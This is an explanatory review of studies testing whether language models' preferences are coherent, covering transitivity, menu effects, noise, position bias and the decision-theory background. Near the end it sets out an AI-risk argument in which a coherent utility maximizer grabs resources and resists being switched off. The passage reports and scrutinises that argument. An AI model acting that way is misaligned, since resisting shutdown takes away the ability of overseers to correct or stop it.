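The table covers the six models that the researchers tested both with and without reasoning (working through the question in writing before answering). The last two columns give the share of curves with a statistically significant upward trend.

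| Model | Strictly monotone, no reasoning | Strictly monotone, reasoning | Upward trend, no reasoning | Upward trend, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

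Bigger models did not consistently score higher. GPT-5.4 scored below the smaller Mini with and without reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model, scored 60.0%, slightly above GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Reasoning helped all three GPT-5.4 models a lot, made little difference to Opus and Nemotron, and lowered GLM-4.5's score.

Scores also varied by subject, and were lowest for religion and personal freedom and highest for life and species. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce real disagreements in their training texts. But only one ladder was about religion, three were about personal freedom and four about life and species, so the pattern could easily come from the particular statements.

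### How often would a coherent model fail?

A single answer out of 20 can make a curve dip, so a model might fail by chance even if its true probabilities rose at every step. Ajayi and colleagues give 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.90 as an example of a curve that passes. If these were a model's true probabilities and its 20 answers at each step were independent, there would be only a 40% chance that the observed win rates never fell, based on the binomial distribution.

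A gentler curve passes much less often. If the true probabilities rise from 0.35 to 0.65 in steps of 0.05, the first two win rates alone come out in the wrong order 31% of the time, and the whole curve passes less than 4% of the time.

The real experiment had less noise than this. The researchers set the temperature to 0, so a model should give nearly the same answer to the same prompt each time, and they report that most win rates were close to 0 or 1. But even rare stray answers can make a curve fail. Suppose a model chooses the unrelated statement over the three lowest steps of a ladder, and the four highest steps over the statement, except for a stray answer 1% of the time. Only about 40% of its curves pass, because one stray answer among the 140 is usually enough to cause a dip. If only 0.1% of its answers are stray, about 90% of its curves pass.

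We can't tell how much incoherence the 59.5% represents without knowing how often the models changed their answers to identical prompts. Ajayi and colleagues describe a check that would help. It simulates each curve 2,000 times from the observed win rates and counts how often the simulated curve never falls. The headline average doesn't account for noise.

Some dips are also compatible with a utility scale even without sampling noise. Suppose an unrelated statement has an average utility of 0 and a variance of 1/2. A ladder step with an average of 1 and the same variance beats it 84% of the time. The next step up has a higher average (1.2) but also a higher variance (1.5), so it beats the statement only 80% of the time. By the usual standard, a model contradicts itself only if it usually prefers the lower step to the statement, the statement to the higher step, and the higher step to the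 lower one. That requires the curve to fall from above 50% to below it.

The criterion is also lenient because a completely flat curve passes. A model that always picks the unrelated statement gets a perfect score, however good the alternative becomes. This may have helped Opus 4.6, whose average win rates hardly changed from step to step. With reasoning, it had the highest share of strictly monotone curves and the lowest share of curves with an upward trend. Across the 16 configurations, the correlation between these two shares is about −0.54.

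In all six models in the table, reasoning lowered the share of curves that trend upward. Part of the large improvement in the GPT-5.4 models may therefore come from more decisive answers, which flatten curves and make stray dips less likely. Reasoning probably did more than make answers decisive, because it also made these models' choices easier to predict from the step and the unrelated statement.

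A version of GLM-4.5 that had not been through the later stages of training scored lowest, at 10.1%. The researchers read its probabilities directly instead of sampling answers. This removes sampling noise, but exact ties almost never occur, so even a tiny dip in a nearly flat curve counts as a failure, which makes the score hard to compare with the others.

### Models that had to do the task they chose

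*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026; not the Wang of the budget experiments) tested 20 models from ten providers and required them to act on their choices. In the first experiment, a model saw two questions from Quora, wrote "A" or "B" on the first line, and then had to answer the question it had picked. In the second, it chose between two professional tasks from GDPval, a collection of work assignments from 44 occupations, and started on the one it chose.

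Nearly all the models had a marked preference for questions designed to elicit the kind of reflective essay that models write when given a free choice of topic. They avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. In a third experiment, they chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. They tended to pick the shorter one more often when the task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative.

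Wang and colleagues then counted cycles and found that more capable models had fewer of them on the Quora questions. The correlation between a general index of capability and the logarithm of the cycle rate was −0.67. With six other measures of capability, it ranged from −0.64 to −0.82.

Many models also strongly favoured the option in one position, either first or second. On the professional tasks, Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first option by odds of about 257 to 1. Because the experiment put each pair in a random order, a model that always picks the first option is effectively choosing at random, and 25% of its triples will be cycles. Mazeika and colleagues' design uses both orders equally, so the same model would look indifferent between all the options.

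When Wang and colleagues left out the models with strong position bias, the Quora correlation weakened to −0.60 among the remaining 14 models. On the professional tasks it was only −0.25 among 13 models, which could easily be chance. They prefer the results for all 20 models because they consider a cycle incoherent whatever causes it. That is reasonable for somebody who has to rely on a model's answers, but the filtered results are more informative about whether capable models have better-ordered preferences *over tasks*. They support that claim for the Quora questions, but not clearly for the professional tasks.

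### Does coherence grow with capability?

Mazeika et al. and Wang et al. found that it does, but Ajayi et al. found no such trend. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments measured different things.

The 500 outcomes in *Utility Engineering* are very diverse, and a model doesn't need finely graded values to compare $5,000 with a ceramic mug consistently. Neighbouring steps on a ladder differ much less, and Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge that a model may not be able to tell some of them apart. A model could therefore become better at ranking very different outcomes without responding more smoothly to small improvements.

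Decisiveness also affects the measures differently. By the formula q(1 − q), a model that picks its favourite more reliably has fewer cycles, even if its ranking is no better. Wang and colleagues found that more capable models had stronger preferences. On the ladders, a more decisive model may pass because its curves are flat, or fail because a clear change in preference between two steps produces a large dip.

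Capability also differs from size. Mazeika and colleagues, like Wang and colleagues, compared models by their test scores, and the models ranged from small and weak to some of the best available at the time. Ajayi and colleagues relied mainly on three sizes of GPT-5.4, which are too few to establish a trend. They also suggest that developers may have trained the smaller ones to imitate larger models, a process called distillation, which would blur any effect of size. Reasoning makes a model more capable without making it bigger. It raised the coherence scores of all three GPT-5.4 models, so this part of the ladder experiment may support a link between coherence and capability.

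The ladder data also include a test where a model chooses between two steps of the same ladder, which is more like the test in *Utility Engineering*. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 Nano picked the better step 95.8% of the time, Mini 98.4% and the full model 99.0%. With reasoning, the figures were 98.5%, 99.2% and 99.4%. The larger models did better on this measure, though all three scored close to the maximum.

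An early benchmark, *STEER* (Raman, Lundy and colleagues, 2024), also found that larger models did better. It gave 14 models multiple-choice questions about economic rationality, and those with fewer than 40 billion parameters did not reliably beat random guessing. Every question had a correct answer, so the benchmark measured whether a model could identify the rational choice rather than whether its own preferences were consistent.

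The evidence supports only the claim that more capable models contradict themselves less often when they compare clearly different options in pairs. It is still unclear whether they also respond more consistently to small changes in an option. Settling that question would require ladders, a wide range of models and a correction for noise.

### A better prize did not produce better work

If a model's fitted utilities describe what it is trying to bring about, they should affect more than its answers to questions about preferences. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* by offering models prizes for good writing.

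One study fitted a separate utility scale for each of seven models in each of four areas: saving people of different religions, saving people of different countries, saving animals of different species, and political policies. The 28 scales predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and none predicted fewer than 88.9%.

The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a contest in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. That outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three other models judged the two entries without knowing which version had produced each one.

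The table shows how often the first version in each comparison won, leaving out ties. Each of the seven models did four kinds of writing, which makes 28 combinations.

| Comparison | First version won | Combinations with a clear improvement |
|---|---|---|
| High-utility prize or low-utility prize | 51.2% | 0 of 28 |
| Strong appeal for effort or no appeal | 76.8% | 25 of 28 |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 10 of 28 |
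| Harmful prize or no prize | 40.5% | – |

The 95% confidence interval for the first row runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so any effect of the prize was far smaller than the effect of asking for more effort. Larger gaps in utility made no reliable difference, and letting the models reason before they wrote the essays didn't help either.

The appeal for effort improved the writing, so the models could have done better. Without that result, one explanation might have been that they were already doing their best. A chooser with no reason to save effort should try as hard as it can for any prize that is better than none, and saving one person is a good outcome even if it ranks below saving a thousand.

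A model might also ignore the prize because it doesn't believe in the sponsor, or because the prompt told it to focus only on the task. But the models wrote noticeably worse when winning would fund something harmful, which counts against both explanations. Zhou and Ackerman picked harmful causes that developers had probably trained the models to oppose, so the worse writing may reflect safety training rather than the fitted utilities.

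Zhou and Ackerman conclude that these methods do not find desires that motivate models the way an animal's preferences motivate the animal. Their experiment supports this for effort on writing tasks, in models that were not the most advanced available. It does not show that the paired choices were meaningless, and the scales passed a check much like the ladder test. Within each religion, country or species, the utilities rose almost perfectly with the number saved, with an average rank correlation of 0.9998. This check is easier to pass than the ladder test because numbers are easier to order than descriptions, and because each scale pools thousands of answers, which removes most of the noise that can spoil a single curve.

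A further hypothesis is that a utility function fitted to a model's choices also governs some other behaviour, such as how hard the model works, but this hypothesis failed here.

### Transitive choices between gambles

Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, used gambles that psychologists had designed to look for cycles in people's choices. One set had five gambles, ranging from a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of winning $4.00. Each gamble offered a slightly better chance of a slightly smaller prize than the one before. The researchers collected 60,000 choices from ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, using five sets of gambles and six ways of writing the prizes and probabilities.

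Because the models did not always give the same answer, Song and colleagues tested two probabilistic versions of transitivity:

- *Weak stochastic transitivity*: if A beats B at least half the time, and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least half the time.
- *The mixture model*: the chooser draws a strict ranking at random on each occasion and follows it. With up to five options, this requires that P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) is never more than 1.

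Suppose a language model takes the apple over the pear 90% of the time, and the pear over the quince 90% of the time. Weak stochastic transitivity requires it to take the apple over the quince at least 50% of the time, but the mixture model requires at least 80%. If the first two figures are 60% instead, weak stochastic transitivity still requires at least 50%, but the mixture model requires only 20%.

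The researchers tested each version of transitivity 300 times, once for every combination of language model, gambles and wording. They found substantial evidence against the mixture model in 10 cases and against weak stochastic transitivity in one. The tests are demanding because, with five options, only 5% of all possible sets of choice probabilities satisfy the mixture model and 12% satisfy weak stochastic transitivity.

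All 11 violations came from models with extra training for conversation or following instructions, and 7 of them came from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Six occurred with the same wording, which put a dollar sign before the prize and gave the probability as a percentage.

These results don't show that the extra training makes models less rational. A model that always picks the first gamble, whatever it is, has a win rate of exactly one half for every pair once the two orders are combined, which satisfies both versions of transitivity. The models without the extra training may have passed because they had few preferences to contradict, and the test can't distinguish this from having a consistent ranking.

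### Longer menus

Experiments that offer only pairs of options can't test contraction, the condition that the best option on a menu remains best when others are removed. Upadhyay tested it in *Do LLM Recommenders Obey Preference Axioms?* by having four small open models recommend films from MovieLens, a collection of film ratings. Upadhyay also tested Sen's expansion condition and the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that a preference between two films not depend on what else is on the list.

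| Condition | Violations, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| Transitivity | 5% to 13% |
| Expansion | 4% to 6% |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | 30% to 59% |
| Contraction | 37% to 65% |

The models were fairly transitive when they compared films in pairs, with a cycle rate well below the 25% expected from random answers. Their choices from longer lists were much less consistent. The low rate of expansion violations is weaker evidence of consistency than it seems, because a model can violate that condition only if it first treats two films as equally good, which may not happen often.

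Whether a rate of contraction violations is high depends on the length of the lists. If a model picks a film at random from a list, then picks at random again from a shorter list that still includes that film, it violates contraction half the time when the shorter list has two films and 80% of the time when it has five. A rate of 65% would therefore be worse than chance with two films but better than chance with five.

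All four models had at most about 8 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better. Still, a model that scores high for coherence on paired comparisons may not choose consistently from a menu, as it must when it recommends a film or picks one of several products to buy.

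## What can cause a language model to violate the axioms?

The film recommenders that made inconsistent choices on longer lists may have made careless errors, been influenced by the order of the films, or responded sensibly to something else on the list. A violation shows that no single stable utility function explains the recorded choices, but not why. A model might apply a stable ranking badly, switch between several rankings, have an incomplete ranking, or respond to factors that the experimenter left out of the description. These explanations predict different patterns of choices, so further experiments can often distinguish them.

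### Mistakes in reading and arithmetic

A budget prompt requires a model to read prices and work out what it can afford, and mistakes in doing so can make its choices violate the axioms. Suppose the fruit shopper swaps the two prices when she reads them. On Monday, when apples cost $1 and pears $2, she buys 2 apples and 4 pears. On Tuesday, when the prices are reversed, she makes the same mistake and buys 4 apples and 2 pears. Her purchases contradict each other at the true prices, but not at the prices she thought she was paying, since each bundle she chose would then have cost $8 and the other $10.

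With two goods, a model that confuses points per unit with units per point inverts the relative price. An experimenter can check for this mistake by recomputing the CCEI with the prices swapped. If the score rises to 1, misreading is a plausible explanation. This check would be worth trying on GPT-3.5's choices, which became much less consistent when the prompt gave prices as points per unit instead of units per point.

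Arithmetic mistakes should be rare in most budget prompts, where the numbers are short, but more common if the experimenter uses long decimals. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) found that leading models made more mistakes in addition as the numbers got longer. Most of these mistakes came from misaligning the two numbers or mishandling a carry when two digits added up to 9 or 10.

Asking the model again may not help. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the same slip in several sampled answers suggests a shared failure of computation, not just chance, and that a longer answer doesn't directly check the sums. A better test for calculation errors is to let the model calculate with a program, or to include every bundle's cost in the prompt. Andrews reports that in *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), models that reasoned for longer followed the axioms of expected utility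 much more closely. Either fewer calculation errors or more decisive answers would explain that result.

The direction of a model's errors can also indicate their cause. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) examined a poker-playing agent that wrote down its estimates and its rule before it acted. The agent then misapplied the rule in 218 cases, and 99.5% of these errors were cautious ones in which it called, checked or folded when it should have raised under the rule. An agent that couldn't compare two numbers would err in both directions about equally often. This agent let phrases such as "marginal strength" override the comparison, even though the numbers were usually far apart.

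### Random sampling

Economists have long had to allow for people who choose differently when they face the same menu twice. In a random utility model, each option has a fixed utility plus a random amount drawn anew for each choice, and the person takes the option with the highest total. *Random Utility with Aggregation* (2025) uses an equivalent definition, in which the person draws a new ranking of the options from a probability distribution before each choice and follows it. A single record of such a person's choices may well contain cycles.

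Joy Buchanan and Joshua Foster show in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that a language model's sampling rule is exactly a model of this kind. Before producing a token, the model computes a score uᵢ, called a logit, for every token *i* in its vocabulary. The software then turns the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ),

where τ is the temperature and the sum runs over all the tokens. A chooser would have the same probabilities if it added τ times a random number to each score and took the highest total, provided the random numbers came from a bell-like but lopsided curve called the Gumbel distribution. Economists who use this model on people have to infer the scores from choices. With a model whose weights are public, they can read the scores directly.

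Suppose the token for "apple" has a score of 2, the token for "pear" has a score of 1, and no other token has a real chance of being picked. The model picks the apple 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% of the time at 0.5 and more than 99.99% of the time at 0.1. If sampling alone causes the violations, the model should pick the higher-scoring option more than half the time at any temperature, and it should pick the lower-scoring option mostly when the scores are similar. An experimenter can therefore run the axiom test on the model's most likely answers, and any violations that remain have another cause. Changing GPT-3.5's temperature barely affected its CCEI, so sampling can't explain why rewording the prices lowered the CCEI so much.

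The formula covers single-token answers, which is why Buchanan and Foster made their models reply with one letter. A model that reasons before answering samples many tokens, and an early token may change the reasoning that follows. The experimenter then has to sample the whole response many times to estimate the probability of each answer.

This model also makes a strong prediction, called the independence of irrelevant alternatives, that the odds between two options don't depend on what else is available. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) describes a well-known objection. Suppose a commuter drives half the time and takes a red bus half the time, and the bus company adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical. If the odds between the car and the red bus stayed the same, the commuter would choose each of the three options a third of the time. More plausibly,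 the commuter would still drive half the time.

Other random utility models can represent the commuter's choices, because they can use only rankings that place the two buses next to each other. But no random utility model allows a new option to make an existing one more likely to be chosen, which sometimes happens when people choose. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) describes the attraction effect, in which adding a decoy that is clearly worse than one of two options, but not clearly worse than the other, reverses which of the two people choose more often.

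Buchanan and Foster tested twelve models on portfolios described by their expected return and standard deviation. They measured the odds of a model choosing one portfolio over another, and how those odds changed when they added a third portfolio that was worse than both. On their index, 1 means that the odds stayed the same. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.92 (a 17% change in the odds), and Gemma 4 scored 0.12 (a 15-fold change). If a model never picks the inferior portfolio, the probabilities of choosing the original two still add up to 1. Any change in the odds then means that adding the third portfolio made one of the original two more likely to be chosen, which no random utility model allows.

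However, the index can make small changes look large. A move from 99% to 99.9% multiplies the odds by about ten but would hardly ever alter a choice. The same models ranked pairs of portfolios quite consistently, with transitivity scores from 0.857 to 1. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the models' rankings are fairly stable but the strength of their preferences is not.

### Wording and order

Buchanan and Foster measured the effect of position by offering each model two identical portfolios labelled A and B. Several models, including Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemma 4, almost always picked the same letter.

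Presenting every pair in both orders separates a bias toward the first option from a preference between the options. Suppose a model adds 1 to the score of whichever option comes first and otherwise scores an apple 0.6 higher than a pear. The apple leads by 1.6 when it comes first, and the pear leads by 0.4 when it comes first. Half the difference between these leads is 0.6, the preference for the apple, and half their sum is 1, the bonus for coming first. With only one sampled answer per order, the model would usually choose the apple in one and the pear in the other, so it would seem to contradict itself even though its preference never changed.

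A model might also have a different ranking in each format. Its choices would then pass the test within each format but fail when the analyst combined formats. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) gave five models moral dilemmas at six levels of severity and in two orders of presentation, which produced twelve sets of choices per model. In 36 of the 60 sets, the choices fitted a single ranking. GPT-5.2 had the most sets that fitted, with 10 of its 12.

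Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, suggest that a model infers a guiding principle from each prompt, so a small change in context can change which principle it follows. They compared answers to 23 general questions with choices in specific scenarios. The share of answers favouring a given principle differed between the two by an average of 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

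Many of these differences need not be contradictions, because some scenarios change the substance of the general question. One general question asks whether people put looks before money when they choose a partner. In the matching scenario, the model plays "Peter" and picks between two women, but Peter need not be typical. Another general question is about sacrificing one life to save five, and one of its scenarios sacrifices two. A test of the effect of wording must keep the substance the same. It should also use a new conversation for each version, as Gu and colleagues did.

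### Several choosers in one record

Suppose two shoppers each have $10 to spend every day. One always spends $2 on apples and $8 on pears, while the other always spends $8 on apples and $2 on pears.

| Shopper | Monday: apples $1, pears $2 | Tuesday: apples $2, pears $1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pear lover | 2 apples, 4 pears | 1 apple, 8 pears |
| Apple lover | 8 apples, 1 pear | 4 apples, 2 pears |

The pear lover maximizes a × b⁴ and the apple lover maximizes a⁴ × b, where *a* is the number of apples and *b* the number of pears. Each shopper's choices satisfy GARP at any prices. But if the pear lover shops on Monday and the apple lover on Tuesday, and an analyst treats both purchases as one person's, the combined record violates GARP. It matches the fruit shopper's record of (2, 4), then (4, 2), with a CCEI of 0.8.

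If a coin toss decides which of two shoppers makes each purchase, there is a 25% chance that two purchases, one at each of two sets of prices, will violate GARP. With ten purchases, five at each set of prices, the chance of a violation is 94%.

The example matters for language models because they can play many characters. *Agentic Economic Modeling* (2025) uses this ability to simulate a community of customers as a weighted mixture of personas. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) instead treats variation in a model's answers as noise around a single set of preferences. Either account could explain why a model chooses an apple 70% of the time.

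Choices among three options can sometimes separate the two. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) uses an example that goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. Suppose three personas appear equally often, with these rankings:

- apple, pear, quince
- pear, quince, apple
- quince, apple, pear

The apple beats the pear, the pear beats the quince, and the quince beats the apple, each two thirds of the time. This cycle violates weak stochastic transitivity, even though each persona ranks the fruits consistently. A single noisy ranking can't produce the cycle if the higher-ranked option wins each pair more often than not.

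Some data fit one noisy ranking but no mixture of fixed rankings. Song and colleagues' Llama models violated the mixture model more often than they violated weak stochastic transitivity. In the moral dilemmas, too, the single-ranking model fitted every language model's choices best. A single noisy ranking is a looser requirement than a mixture, so it should fit more often, but these results give little support to the idea that randomly drawn personas explain most violations in paired choices. They don't rule out that particular prompts evoke particular personas.

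A direct check is to fix one role per record, as Andrews suggests. If pooling choices from different roles causes the violations, they should nearly disappear within each role. When nobody has assigned roles, an analyst can try sorting the choices into a few consistent groups. Any record can be split into consistent groups if there are enough of them, so the grouping is informative only if it also predicts new choices.

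### Options the chooser can't compare

Preferences are *incomplete* when a chooser neither prefers one of two options nor considers them equally good. The economist Thomas Schelling once went to buy an encyclopedia, found two attractive ones, and left with neither because he couldn't decide between them. He would happily have bought either if it had been the only one in the shop. Someone who has to choose anyway may choose one option today and the other tomorrow.

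Incomplete preferences could also explain the fruit shopper's choices. If she can't compare (2, 4) with (4, 2), taking one of them shows only that she didn't think the other was better. Her preferences may still be stable and transitive over the bundles she can compare.

Contradictions could also come from preferences that are complete but circular. Complete preferences satisfy WARP even if they aren't transitive, so a chooser whose only problem is circular preferences should violate GARP only through chains of three or more choices. These explanations can be distinguished this way with three goods but not with two, because with two goods every GARP violation contains a WARP violation.

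In *Ever Since Allais*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2025) had 168 students make 50 choices each among three assets, exactly one of which would pay out, with equal probability. Only 27 students satisfied GARP. The other 141 all violated WARP as well, so circular preferences alone can't explain any student's failure. Although 23 students also had longer cycles that contained no pairwise contradiction, the CCEI needed to remove the WARP violations differed from the ordinary CCEI for only four students.

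That doesn't prove that the students' preferences were incomplete, since misreading, noise and changing tastes also produce pairwise contradictions. Dembo and colleagues found signs of mistakes. The assets were equally likely to pay, so nobody should have held more of an expensive one than of a cheaper one. Swapping the two quantities would have given the same chances of the same payments for less money. About 63% of the students scored above 0.95 when the test allowed any increasing utility function, but only 28% did when the function also had to rule out such waste. An inability to compare the two portfolios can't explain this waste, because they amount to the same gamble.

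Missing information doesn't seem to be the main cause either. In the companion experiment, where two of the three probabilities were unknown, 13% of people satisfied GARP, compared with 16% here. Dembo and colleagues describe the two distributions of scores as strikingly similar.

A more direct test is to let people decline to choose. In *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022) asked students to choose headsets from menus of two to five. One group had to pick something from every menu, while the other could postpone the decision for a fee of 50 pence or £1, charged if that menu later counted. According to the paper's supplement, 56% of the students who had to choose had no WARP violations, compared with 72% of those who could postpone. Part of the gap may arise because students who postpone make fewer choices that could contradict each other. But among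 those who did postpone, incomplete preferences generally explained the whole pattern of choosing and postponing better than utility maximization did.

Difficulty in comparing the options is only one possible cause of postponing a choice. *Indecisiveness, Undesirability and Overload Revealed Through Rational Choice Deferral* (Gerasimou, 2016) distinguishes it from disliking all the options and from having too many of them. Offering the model each option alone, in pairs, and in long menus would help separate these causes. In a later analysis that distinguished indecision from indifference, Gerasimou (2021) found that incomplete preferences best explained the choices of 22% of participants.

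Experimenters can also let a language model decline to choose. *Mind the Gap* (2026) adds the answers "Equal" and "Depends" to the two actions in a moral dilemma. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) argues that without such answers, a forced comparison treats a choice made under conflict as a decisive judgment. But a model may not use these answers when it should. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models partial information about preferences and asked them to compare bundles that the information couldn't rank. The models almost never answered "can't decide", even though they got the comparisons with a definite answer right.

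Adding a small improvement to one option can help distinguish indifference from incomplete preferences without relying on the model's account of itself. Suppose a model picks a mug and a pen equally often. If it is indifferent, attaching a dollar to the pen should make it choose the pen. If it still splits its choices evenly, yet always prefers the pen with the dollar to the pen alone, incompleteness is a better explanation. Another possible explanation is that the extra dollar is easier to notice when the model compares two pens than when it compares a pen with a mug.

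### Reasons that come from the menu

A polite guest likes cake but never takes the largest slice. She takes the small slice when offered a small and a medium one, but takes the medium slice when the host adds a large one. Her choices violate contraction, even though they make sense.

In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, the economist Amartya Sen (1993) uses this kind of example to argue that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. Unlike two statements, two acts can contradict each other only if we assume something about what the person is trying to do. The guest's choices would be inconsistent if she wanted as much cake as possible, but they are consistent if she wants as much as she can have without seeming greedy.

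A menu can also carry information about the options on it. In an example that Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa published in 1957, a diner chooses chicken when the restaurant offers only chicken and steak, but steak when it also offers frog's legs. The diner infers from the frog's legs that the kitchen is skilled enough to cook a good steak. A language model that recommends films could likewise infer something about the viewer from the rest of the list, so some of the film recommenders' contraction violations may have been sensible.

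Explanations of this kind predict that the choice will change in the same way whenever a particular option is on the menu. An experimenter can test one by keeping the menus the same and removing the reason. For example, the host can say that everyone else has eaten, or the waiter can say that a famous chef runs the kitchen. If the choice still depends on whether the large slice or the frog's legs are available, the proposed reason was not the cause.

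An explanation for a violation also has to fit the task. GPT-3.5 tended to buy more of whichever money payoff cost more. Shoppers may buy more of an expensive fruit because they take its price as a sign of quality, but this can't explain GPT-3.5's choices, because a dollar has no hidden quality.

### What a new description costs

The usual reply to Sen is that the analyst described the options badly, because taking the medium slice when it is the largest is a different act from taking it when a larger one remains. Suppose the small, medium and large slices are worth 1, 2 and 3 to the guest, and embarrassment subtracts 1.5 from the value of taking the largest slice on the plate. On the first plate, the small slice is then worth 1 and the medium 0.5. On the second, the three slices are worth 1, 2 and 1.5. The guest therefore maximizes a single utility function by taking the small slice from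 the first plate and the medium slice from the second.

The reply makes the choices consistent with utility maximization, but as with Shah's function, the same move can make any choices consistent with it. We can measure how much this weakens the test by counting the records that a strict ranking can explain. As with the three fruits, there are 24 possible records with one choice from each menu. The table shows how many of them a strict ranking can explain under different descriptions of a slice.

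| What the analyst allows to matter | Records explained, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Size | 6 |
| Size, and whether the slice is the largest on the plate | 10 |
| The same, if a bigger slice is better whenever both or neither are the largest | 5 |
| Everything else on the plate | 24 |

In the last row, every slice on every plate is a separate option, so no choice can refute the theory. In the second row, the theory rules out less than before. The third row restores what was lost by adding an assumption about what the guest likes, and the theory still explains her manners. A richer description of the options can therefore still allow a demanding test, provided that the analyst specifies how the added features may affect choices.

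*External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2008) proposes a systematic version. The analyst first states a norm that rules out certain options on certain menus, then asks whether one ranking explains the choices among the remaining options. Under the norm "never take the largest slice", the guest has more than one permitted option only when all three slices are on the plate. Only 2 of the 24 records pass, so this test is stricter than the original. The test depends on getting the norm from a source other than the choices it is supposed to explain.

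Some philosophers would limit redescription differently, by treating two options as different only if the difference could give a reasonable person grounds for a preference. Being the last slice might count as such a difference, but being labelled A rather than B would not. Andrews's rule that contradictions between paraphrases count as violations has the same effect for language models, since it stops the analyst from treating a change of wording as a change of option. Sen (1996), in *Is the Idea of Purely Internal Consistency of Choice Bizarre?*, accepted that there are practical reasons to use consistency conditions, but denied that anyone could defend or interpret them without referring to something outside the choices. Researchers should therefore write down how they will describe the options and which reasons they will permit before they see the choices.

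### Stopping at good enough

Satisficing can look like position bias, because a satisficer takes the first acceptable option. But if the first option is bad, a satisficer passes over it, while a model with a strong enough position bias still takes it. To distinguish satisficing from maximizing, the experimenter can put an acceptable option first and a plainly better version of it second. A satisficer takes the first option even though the second is better, which a maximizer would not do.

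The models in Buchanan and Foster's experiment rejected portfolios that were plainly worse than the alternative, which is evidence against satisficing with a low threshold. But satisficing with a threshold that none of the portfolios met would have produced the same choices. The test also does not show what a model would do with a hundred products to read, where stopping early would save much more effort.

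### Which check separates which explanation

| Explanation | Pattern it predicts | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Reading or arithmetic errors | More violations with awkward numbers; the same slip on repetition | Print every bundle's cost or allow a calculator; recompute the CCEI with prices swapped |
| Random sampling | Upsets mostly between nearly equal options; fewer at low temperature | Test the most likely answers, or the token probabilities |
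| Wording and order | Choices agree within a format but conflict across formats | Present both orders; change the wording and nothing else |
| Several personas pooled | Each persona is consistent; the combined choices may run in a circle | Fix one role per record and test each role separately |
| Incomplete preferences | Reversals between options that are hard to compare; small improvements don't settle them | Allow the model to decline; improve one option slightly |
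| Reasons that depend on the menu | The same change whenever a particular option appears | Keep the menu and remove the reason |
| Satisficing | The first acceptable option wins, even over a better one | Put a plainly better version later in the list |

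## Does consistency show that an AI system will pursue goals dangerously?

People who worry about AI have a reason of their own to care about these axioms. Some have argued that any sufficiently capable system will come to obey them, and that a system that obeys them is dangerous. The argument has four steps:

1. A capable agent avoids *dominated* choices. A choice is dominated if another would have left the agent better off in some respect it cares about and worse off in none.
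2. An agent that avoids dominated choices has coherent preferences, which here means preferences that satisfy the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern.
3. An agent with coherent preferences acts as if it were maximizing expected utility.
4. An expected utility maximizer pursues its goals at other people's expense, for instance by taking resources or resisting anyone who tries to switch it off.

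Two of the four axioms are completeness and transitivity, and the other two concern gambles. *Independence* requires that a preference between two gambles stay the same when we mix each with a third gamble in the same proportion. *Continuity* requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is better than B and another is worse.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that agents with coherent preferences act like expected utility maximizers, so nobody disputes that step. But an agent can maximize utility without pursuing anything we would recognize as a goal, as Shah's trivial utility function shows. The other disputes are about whether capable agents must become coherent and what coherent agents want.

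### Paying to go in a circle

Yudkowsky sets out the case for coherence in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). Suppose a diner prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. She is about to get a slice of mushroom pizza.

| Offer | Why she accepts | What she has afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Pineapple instead of mushroom, for one cent | She prefers pineapple to mushroom | Pineapple, one cent poorer |
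| Onion instead of pineapple, free | She prefers onion to pineapple | Onion, one cent poorer |
| Mushroom instead of onion, free | She prefers mushroom to onion | Mushroom, one cent poorer |

She could have had the same slice and kept her cent. This is a *money pump*, because someone could repeat the offers until she had no money left. Any consistent ranking of the three toppings would have prevented this, and the argument gives no reason to prefer one consistent ranking over another.

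Yudkowsky gives a similar argument for independence. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference requires

u($1 million) > 0.9 × u($5 million),

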